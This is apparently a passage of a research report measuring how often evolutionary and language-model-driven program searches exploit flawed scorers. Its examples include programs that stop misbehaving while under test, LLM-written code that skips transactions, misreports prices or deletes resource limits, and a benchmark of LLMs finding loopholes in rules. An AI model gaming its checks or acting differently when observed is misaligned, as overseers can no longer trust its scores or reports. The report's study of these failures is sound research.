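| Empty list from a sorting program | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Circuits that amplify radio signals | unknown | unknown | unknown | 20 | "some", at most 10 |
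| Blinking platforms in Q*bert | 798 | up to thousands | about 800,000 per 1,000 generations | 3 | 1 |

If u, the chance that one evaluation produces the exploit, is constant, the share of runs that find it gives an estimate of u:

u ≈ −ln(1 − share of runs)/E

Only the Q*bert case has enough data to estimate the rate. With 1,000 generations, E is about 800,000 and the rate is about 1 in 2 million. With 5,000 generations, the rate would be about 1 in 10 million.

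These estimates are very imprecise. With one success in three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of successful runs is about 1% to 91%. For 1,000 generations, the rate could be from about 1 in 95 million to 1 in 340,000.

The rate was almost certainly not constant either, because a network had to complete the first level before it could trigger the bug. After the first fifth of the training time, no run had an average score above 8,000, so the exploit probably became established later. The early evaluations may have had almost no chance of finding it directly, but they produced the networks from which later evaluations could find it.

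Selection also biases this estimate, since Q*bert is in the table only because a run found the bug. If the true chance were 5% per run, three runs would have a 14% chance of finding the exploit at least once, and whenever they did, the estimated share would be at least 33%. Estimates taken only from cases where someone found an exploit will be too high on average.

For the radio circuits, the evaluation budget is unknown, but uE can be estimated from the share of runs that found the exploit. If each run contributed one circuit and "some" means at least two, that share was 10% to 50%, so uE was between about 0.1 and 0.7. At a constant rate, doubling the number of evaluations would have raised a run's chance of finding the exploit from 10% to 19%, or from 50% to 75%. The exploit was therefore probably rare enough for some runs to miss, but common enough that a modestly larger search would have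 found it more often.

If every run finds the exploit, the formula gives an infinite rate, so the runs can only set a lower bound. For example, if 20 out of 20 runs find it, the rate is at least about 2/E at 95% confidence. If no run finds it, the rule of three gives an upper bound, but collections of exploits rarely include such cases.

### Easy exploits and repeated exploits

Most of these exploits look easy to reach. Falling over and amplifying noise could both evolve through small changes that each raised the score, while returning an empty list or braking violently needs only a crude change in behaviour. This supports the view that a broad basin or a high sampling probability matters more than a large population. But the pattern may also reflect which exploits people notice and report.

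A robot experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici gives more direct evidence about basin size. They evolved two-wheeled robots with two light sensors to drive towards a light. The textbook solution steers smoothly, with small corrections to the left and right, but many evolved robots spun their way to the light. Watson and Ficici found that a very large part of the search space produces spinning, while smooth steering needs a delicate balance between the sensors and occupies a tiny part. The experiment shows that one solution can win over another because the search is far more likely to find it, although spinning was not an exploit, since the robots did reach the light.

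Lehman and colleagues also describe how Richard Lenski's team used Avida to evolve programs that could tell whether two numbers were equal. About half of the populations succeeded. Several successful lineages included harmful mutations, two of which halved the program's fitness. This confirms that a search can cross a fitness valley, but the result was not an exploit because Lenski's team intended to reward the final behaviour.

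At least five of the stories, including those of Sims and Krcah, describe more than one exploit of the same system. William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms first put every atom at the same point in space. After physicists corrected the energy model, the search found another impossible arrangement. The Q*bert experiments also produced a second trick, in which the player repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms.

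In the fifth case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that outpaced its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stop copying while the test ran. Ofria then randomised the inputs, and the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

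These cases suggest that many scorers have several loopholes, so closing one may leave others for the search to find. They do not show how the loopholes differ in rarity, which determines how quickly a larger search would find more.

### Wrong repairs that pass every test

Counts of exploits are much better for program repair, because researchers can collect all the repairs that pass a set of tests and check which are correct. A repair that passes every test but is wrong is a fitness exploit.

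The most detailed counts come from Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*. They studied two repair tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real defects in eight open-source programs. Each tool lists possible changes, or patches, and tests the ones that look most promising first, rather than evolving them. SPR ranks patches by hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model trained on successful repairs by human programmers.

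Long and Rinard compared 16 versions of the search space. For the 24 defects that had a correct patch in at least one version, they ran each tool for up to 12 hours per version and recorded every patch that passed all the tests. The correct patches were small and matched the developers' repairs, so it was clear which patches were correct.

With SPR's standard search space, 2,558 patches passed every test for the 11 defects outside the programming language PHP. Only eight were correct, so there were about 320 exploits for every intended solution. For the 13 PHP defects, 197 patches passed and 15 were correct, a ratio of about 12 to one. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's larger test suite, which had 8,471 tests, while none of the other seven programs had more than 773.

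These totals combine many defects, so a few defects with unusually many wrong patches could dominate them. But the true ratios may be worse, because both tools test the most promising patches first and often ran out of time before testing the rest.

Long and Rinard then enlarged the search space by letting the tools insert more complex conditions and expressions and by raising the number of program statements the tools could change from 200 to 2,000. The table shows the results for the defects that had a correct patch in the search space.

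| | Standard space | More complex conditions | Largest space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Prophet: correct patch passed first | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| Prophet: wrong patch passed first | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Prophet: nothing passed in 12 hours | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| SPR: correct patch passed first | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| SPR: wrong patch passed first | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| SPR: nothing passed in 12 hours | 1 | 1 | 8 |

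The largest space contained correct patches for five more defects, but both tools found correct patches first for fewer defects, partly because they ran out of time. The middle column isolates the effect of exploits for Prophet. Allowing more complex conditions added no correct patches for further defects and did not cause Prophet to run out of time, but it quadrupled the number of passing patches Prophet found, from 2,849 to 11,415. Prophet then found a wrong patch first for four more defects. The same change made no difference to SPR's totals, so the order in which a tool tests patches also matters.

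Enlarging the population, unlike enlarging the search space, takes more samples from the same space, so the ratio of exploits to intended solutions among the samples stays the same on average. Suppose a search samples patches at random from a space with 320 wrong passing patches for each correct one. A search large enough to have a 63% chance of sampling a correct patch will also sample about 320 exploits on average. Correct patches and exploits all get a perfect score, so selection doesn't favor the correct ones.

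Evolutionary repair tools provide similar evidence. Long and Rinard describe an earlier study in which only 5 of GenProg's 110 passing patches were correct. According to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches* (2019), most of the passing patches from GenProg and two related tools were equivalent to deleting part of the program in a single change. Kali, which only deletes code, found at least as many correct patches as each of the three. Long and Rinard also cite a finding that GenProg's genetic search did no better than random search on some of the same defects. For exploits that take a single deletion, the number of patches tested probably matters much more than how they are divided between population size and number of generations.

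Results from other collections of bugs are similar. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes Java rewrites of GenProg and Kali and reports that weak tests let clearly incorrect patches through. Long and Rinard report that only 8 of the 42 passing patches examined in that study were undoubtedly correct. A single analyst judged each patch, so some of those judgements may be wrong.

*Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) describes a study that checked repairs by GenProg, a related tool and novice programmers against tests that the repairers had not seen. Most of the tools' patches were wrong, but their correctness did not differ statistically significantly from that of the novices' patches. A high proportion of wrong repairs may therefore result more from the tests than from evolutionary search.

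Better tests can remove exploits. Long and Rinard report that adding at most two tests per defect eliminated all of GenProg's passing patches except the five correct ones. The added tests did not help GenProg repair more defects, because its search space contained so few correct patches.

### What the collected stories leave out

Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories by writing to mailing lists for researchers in the field. They acknowledge that most such results are never published in a journal. Researchers often see an exploit as a nuisance, fix the scorer and publish only the final experiments. The collection therefore doesn't include a count of searches that produced no exploit.

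We can't infer much about how common exploits are from the number of stories without knowing how many projects were run. 100 projects with a 50% chance each of finding an exploit would produce about 50 stories, and so would 1,000 projects with a 5% chance each. The population sizes in the stories are also hard to interpret. If most researchers use a few hundred candidates, most exploits will come from populations of that size, whether or not larger populations find them more often.

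Researchers are also more likely to notice some exploits than others. They can easily see a creature fall over on video, and they are likely to be suspicious of a perfect score on a hard problem. An exploit that scores only a little better than an honest solution may go unrecognised in a published result. Exploits that take a large population to find could be of either kind, so it is unclear how this bias affects their share of the recorded cases.

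Retellings can also introduce errors. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that the Q*bert player loses a life by luring an enemy off the platforms, but earns enough points to gain a new one. Lehman and colleagues write that the game fails to count the lost life. The trick exploits a bug only in the second account, since the first describes the game's ordinary rules.

None of the cases in the table isolates the effect of population size. Chrabaszcz and colleagues came closest. They varied how many top copies the algorithm averages, from 10 to 400, and the best number differed from game to game. But they always generated 798 copies, so the search sampled the same number of candidates in each generation. Averaging fewer copies lets a single exploit pull the centre more strongly. By their formula, the top copy has about 28% of the weight when the algorithm averages 10 copies and 1.5% when it averages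 400. LaBar and Adami did vary population size in Avida, but they counted the logic operations that they had chosen to reward, not exploits.

### An experiment that would isolate population size

A suitable experiment needs a known exploit that a computer can recognise, a scorer that doesn't penalise it, and enough runs to measure how often the search finds it. GenProg's sorting task would work well. The scorer would check only whether the output is in order. A separate check, not used for selection, would test whether the output contains the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would pass the scorer but fail the separate check.

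The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Choose four population sizes, such as 50, 200, 800 and 3,200. Keep the starting program, mutation, crossover, tournament size and replacement rule the same for all of them.
2. Run each population for 100 generations. This measures the combined effect of a larger population and a larger budget.
3. Repeat the experiment with a fixed budget of 80,000 evaluations, which gives the four populations 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 generations respectively. This measures the effect of dividing the same budget differently.
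4. Compare one population of 3,200 with 64 separate populations of 50, all for 25 generations. Both use 80,000 evaluations, so any difference comes from competition and crossover between candidates that would otherwise be in separate populations.
5. Record when an exploit first appears, how far it spreads and whether it is in the final population. Save every candidate, so that researchers can later look for exploits that they did not anticipate.
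6. Repeat everything with starting programs in which the exploit takes one, two or three changes, and with scorers that ignore, reward or penalise the intermediate steps.

In the models, larger populations should find an exploit more often if it takes only one change, the number of generations is fixed and finding it is not already nearly certain. If the total number of evaluations is fixed instead, population size should have little effect on the exploit's first appearance, unless the population settles on something else first. If the exploit takes two changes and the first lowers fitness, the number of generations before it spreads should be greatest at an intermediate population size. If an exploit and a correct program have equal scores and are equally easy to reach, a larger population should have little effect on which one wins.

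Such an experiment needs far more runs than the studies in the table. If an exploit appears in a third of runs, as the Q*bert bug did, doubling the budget should raise this to about 56%, assuming a constant rate of discovery. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 80 runs at each size. Showing that population size makes little difference at a fixed budget takes more runs. Even with 400 at each size, the margin of error for the difference between two sizes would be about 6.5 percentage points.

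Such experiments are rare partly because they take so much computing time. Each Q*bert run occupied 400 processors for ten hours, so 80 runs at the original population size alone would take 320,000 processor-hours. Testing a small sorting program takes a tiny fraction of that time, so it is a more practical place to start.

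## Evidence from evolutionary search with language models

Recent evolutionary searches for programs use a language model in place of random mutation. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs found so far in a prompt and asks the model for a modified version. A scorer runs the new program, and the better-scoring programs are used in later prompts.

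Classical mutation changes a candidate without regard to the effect. A language model tends to propose code that resembles its training data and fits the prompt, so it may often propose a trick that random programs almost never contain.

### How the model changes the sampling probability

A language model writes a program one token at a time, and the probability of a particular program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose an exploit depends on a particular run of 20 tokens. If a search drew each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of writing that run in a given place would be 1 in 10^100. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, given the ones before it, the chance is about 1 in a million, and even a population of 10,000 would almost certainly not contain the exploit. At 0.8, the chance is about 1 in 87, and a population of 100 would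 probably contain it.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Let the Barbarians In* how much training data can shift these probabilities. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, to write a program that orders database transactions, starting from one that ordered them at random. Within 100 iterations the search found the best published algorithm, probably because the model's training data included the paper describing it. Random mutation would have had almost no chance of finding it in 100 attempts. A model could produce a loophole that programmers have written about just as easily.

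The probability also depends on the prompt, which changes throughout the search. *EvoX* (2026) formalises a search strategy as a rule for building each prompt from the programs scored so far. A single sentence of advice can also affect the result. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property, and at first it didn't match the best known constructions. When they added only that a set of the best known size was possible, it came close immediately and eventually found several sets of that size.

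*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) treats language models as search operators with preferences and biases, and finds that a model's skill as an operator is separate from its general ability. The theory's p and u still apply, but their values are specific to a given model and prompt.

Counting proposals can also greatly understate how many candidates a search tries. Many of AlphaEvolve's programs are search procedures that run for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and each may try millions of mathematical constructions. If one construction in ten million exploited a flaw in the scorer, a program that tried a million at random would have about a 10% chance of finding one, and 50 such programs would almost certainly find at least one.

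Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit flaws in its scorers, a behavior they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some scorers checked a condition such as positivity only at selected points, so a function could pass despite being negative between them. Others relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. Georgiev and colleagues do not report how many exploits they saw, so it is unclear whether larger searches found them more often.

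### The schedule that left out 297 transactions

The transaction-scheduling exploit is more informative because its search budget is known. Oved and colleagues had gpt-5-mini write programs for five tasks under three search methods: OpenEvolve, with a population of 40; EvoX, which changes its own selection rule during the search; and AdaEvolve, another adaptive method. They ran each method on each task 40 independent times for 200 iterations, producing 8,000 programs per method and task. For comparison, the model also wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

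Each program had to schedule three sets of 100 transactions. The score rises as the total time of the schedule falls, so leaving out transactions raises it. According to the companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?*, AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each set and scored 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 and scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions from one set, scheduled all of the other two and scored 4,973.

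AdaEvolve appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06 before the programs were checked for missing transactions. Oved and colleagues then reran programs from evolutionary search and independent sampling, and credited only those that scheduled every transaction. At equal token cost, AdaEvolve's factor fell to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because the best programs from all 40 of its runs scheduled every transaction.

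The exploit also distorted the comparison of average scores per run. AdaEvolve's runs averaged 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. But two of the 40 AdaEvolve runs found the three-transaction schedule. If both reached the top score, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, so AdaEvolve's lead probably came entirely from the exploit.

Oved and colleagues don't report how many of the independent samples were exploits, but we can estimate this from their ratios. The best sample scored about 4,200 (21,277 divided by 5.06), so none of the 8,000 came close to the three-transaction schedule's score. The audit left EvoX's ratio unchanged, which suggests that the best sample wasn't a milder version of the exploit either. By the rule of three, the chance that a sample contains the extreme exploit is below about 1 in 2,700 at 95% confidence.

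This is a little surprising, because returning one transaction takes far less code than scheduling 100 well, and random sampling tends to favour simple behaviour. But a language model asked for a scheduler evidently doesn't favour simple behaviour in the same way, and seldom writes code that ignores 99 of the 100 transactions.

These results don't show that evolution finds this exploit more easily than sampling does. If an AdaEvolve proposal and an independent sample were equally likely to produce it, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both discoveries came from AdaEvolve. A sample also uses about a seventh as many tokens as a proposal. AdaEvolve made about 4,000 proposals per discovery, so sampling would use the same number of tokens per discovery if 1 sample in 28,000 contained the exploit. Ruling out a rate that high at 95% confidence would take about 84,000 samples with no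 exploit among them, ten times as many as the study drew.

### More runs or longer runs

Running AdaEvolve more times would have found the exploit more often, but running it for longer apparently would not have. *Evolution or Illusion?* reports that AdaEvolve's expected best score on this task peaked at 40 iterations per run. The exploit determines that score, so both runs that found it had probably done so by iteration 40. The other 38 runs did not find it in their remaining 160 iterations.

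If the chance of discovery per iteration were constant, two discoveries would both fall in the first fifth of the runs only 4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the chance falls over time, but a fall would make sense if the search settles early. Once the prompts contain good complete schedules, the model probably writes mostly variations on them.

If 5% of runs find the exploit, forty runs have an 87% chance of finding it at least once. The true share of runs that find it could be from about 0.6% to 17%. Researchers usually run these methods one to three times, so they would probably miss an exploit like this.

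The same uncertainty applies to EvoX, which did not find the exploit in any of its 40 runs. If each run had a 5% chance of finding it, all 40 would miss it 13% of the time. EvoX's selection rule may have avoided the exploit, or the runs may have missed it by chance.

Once a run has found the exploit, the prompts help spread it. Each prompt contains the program to be edited and part of the archive of earlier programs, so a high-scoring exploit becomes an example for the model to imitate. This probably contributed to the run in which copies of the exploit filled the top 69 places. With independent sampling, finding an exploit once doesn't make the next sample more likely to contain it.

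### How often an exploit won

Oved and colleagues also checked the best program from each run on the other tasks. Cloudcast involves planning data transfers between cloud regions, and PRISM involves allocating computing resources to language models. Circle packing and the Heilbronn problem involve finding geometric arrangements.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs won by such a program |
|---|---|---|
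| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with missing transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misreported their price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | Programs that served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The methods, model and number of proposals were the same for every task, yet the share of runs won by an exploit ranged from zero to 18%. The task and its scorer must account for most of this variation. The scorers for the two geometric tasks check the output themselves, which may be why no exploit won there.

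These figures count only winners, so they leave out any exploit that another program outscored. An exploit can also win its own run without affecting the overall result. The Cloudcast programs that sent no data were never the best for any method. However, EvoX's best Cloudcast program misreported its price, and removing it lowered EvoX's advantage over sampling from 1.08 to 1.05.

To find these exploits, the researchers reran a program only if it would beat the best one that had already passed. This took about six checks per run instead of 200.

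After the audit, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations at equal token cost. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, the advantage was 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues attribute this larger advantage to a long path of improvements, on which editing a good program keeps raising the score. Evolution would likewise have an advantage in finding an exploit at the end of such a path. Independent sampling may be better at finding an exploit that fits into one fresh program, because its samples are cheaper.

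### What population size can change in these searches

None of these experiments varied population size alone. OpenEvolve writes one program per iteration, so a run of 200 iterations produces 200 programs whether the population limit is 40 or 400. Population size therefore affects the chance of finding an exploit only by changing which earlier programs appear in the prompts. A larger population can keep mediocre programs available as parents for longer, including any that contain part of an exploit, but it may also use the best programs less often.

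In a related experiment, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one problem with between 2 and 20 parallel threads that shared their best constructions. With more threads, the search beat the best published bound sooner but used more model calls in total. The results were noisy and concerned genuine improvements rather than exploits, but they resemble the runtime results for producing many offspring per generation, where the main benefit is reducing the time to a solution rather than the total number of evaluations.

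Directly testing whether population size affects the chance of finding an exploit would take a lot of compute. If 5% of runs find an exploit at one population size, a test would need about 430 runs at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. If each proposal used as many tokens as AdaEvolve's average on the scheduling task, runs of 200 iterations would use about 2.8 billion tokens for each population size.

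### Population search, independent sampling and reinforcement learning

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) compares search methods by how many known loopholes each recovers. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated systems of rules. Of these, 32 are historical, based on real regulations that authorities later amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed the amendments and asked a language model for plans that would score well under the remaining rules. A method's recall is the share of removed amendments whose loophole at least one of its plans exploits.

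Each method had a budget of 60 plans per system, and the model was Qwen3-30B-A3B. The methods differ in what happens to the proposal distribution between plans:

- Best-of-N draws all its plans from the same model with the same prompt, so the distribution stays fixed.
- Iterative prompting adds a growing list of closed loopholes to the prompt.
- Population search picks two high-scoring plans, has the model combine and alter them, and keeps the best plans for later rounds.
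- Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights after each of ten rounds of six plans, which makes successful kinds of plan more likely. It also closes each loophole it finds.

The table shows recall after all 60 plans. The researchers planted loopholes in the synthetic systems, and the fictional systems have the same loopholes in invented worlds. The last column is an average calculated for this report, weighted by the number of systems in each set.

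| Method | Historical (32) | Synthetic (20) | Fictional (20) | All 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% | 53% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% | 46% |
| Population search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% | 56% |

The historical percentages are consistent with ten amendments per system, or 320 in total. If that is the number, best-of-N recovered 172, population search 171 and reinforcement learning 196. Population search's first successful plan in each system covered 43% of the amendments on average, compared with 34% for best-of-N, but best-of-N caught up by the end of the budget.

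Reinforcement learning led only on the historical systems. Population search roughly matched it on the synthetic systems, and both population search and best-of-N beat it on the fictional ones. Over all 72 systems, the three methods were within about three percentage points of each other, so the results don't support a general ranking.

The results also provide little evidence about population size, which Liu and colleagues denote N_pop without giving its value. They compare breeding plans with drawing them independently (best-of-N), under a budget too small for many rounds of breeding. Best-of-N also supplied the starting population for breeding, so the two methods' similar recall is not surprising.

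The recall figures depend on another language model, Gemini-3-flash, which judged whether a plan and an amendment concerned the same loophole. Its label matched the final human label on 93 of 100 pairs from the historical systems. The first two human annotators agreed on only 83 of those pairs, and a third settled the rest. An amendment counts as recovered if the judge matches it to any of a method's plans, so each plan adds a chance of a false match that could inflate recall. Gemini-3-flash also simulated the outcomes and wrote the rules that closed each loophole, so its errors could affect the search as well as the recall figures.

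Liu and colleagues also extended reinforcement learning from 60 to 600 plans on five historical systems. Scores peaked early in four of them, but the number of different loopholes kept growing, to between 12 and 65 per system. Closing each loophole helps explain the variety, because it forces the model to search for another. The scheduling search did not close loopholes, so one exploit could fill the top of the population.

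### Changing the model, its randomness and its edits

Changing the model affected recall more than choosing between population search and best-of-N. When Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning procedure to four other models, recall on the historical systems was between 46% and 52%, compared with 61% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Population search and best-of-N differed by 0.3 percentage points on the historical systems.

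Temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, may also matter. In three historical systems, reinforcement learning recovered 57% of the amendments at a temperature of 0.3, 70% at the default of 1.0 and 80% at 1.5. Sampling more varied plans seems to uncover more loopholes for the same budget, although the difference between the lowest and highest temperatures is about seven amendments out of 30.

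Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with gemini-2.5-flash and found no exploit among the best programs from 118 runs, compared with three among 120 for gpt-5-mini. If the two models were equally likely to produce an exploit, all three would have come from gpt-5-mini about 13% of the time. The newer runs included three Cloudcast winners that misreported their price, so changing the model didn't remove exploits in general.

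Using a mixture of models can widen the search. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one on a simple problem, and could not find the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem. But some searches did better when they occasionally used a cheaper model, perhaps because it produced different approaches. The same variety could help find exploits that the more expensive model rarely produces.

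The format of the edits determines which exploits are possible. Cheng and colleagues report that letting the model rewrite a whole file made exploits significantly more frequent and subtler than letting it edit only a marked section. On PRISM, a rewritten program deleted the variable that set the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. On Cloudcast, a rewritten program left out some of the data and cut the apparent cost by 90%.

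If the memory limit is outside the marked section, a restricted edit can't delete it, whatever the population size. Cheng and colleagues don't give exploit rates for the two formats, so the size of the overall effect is unknown.

Restricting edits doesn't help when the loophole is inside the section the search is supposed to change. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for policies for discarding parts of a language model's working memory when it processes long texts. The score measured how accurately the model answered questions with the remaining memory. One mutation deleted the few characters of code that limited how much a policy could keep, so the policy kept everything and got an artificially high score.

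Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening the scorer. It now rejects output from a policy that selects individual tokens as invalid unless the policy keeps exactly the permitted number. The check is less strict for policies that keep whole chunks of text, because the chunk-selection code determines how many tokens they keep.
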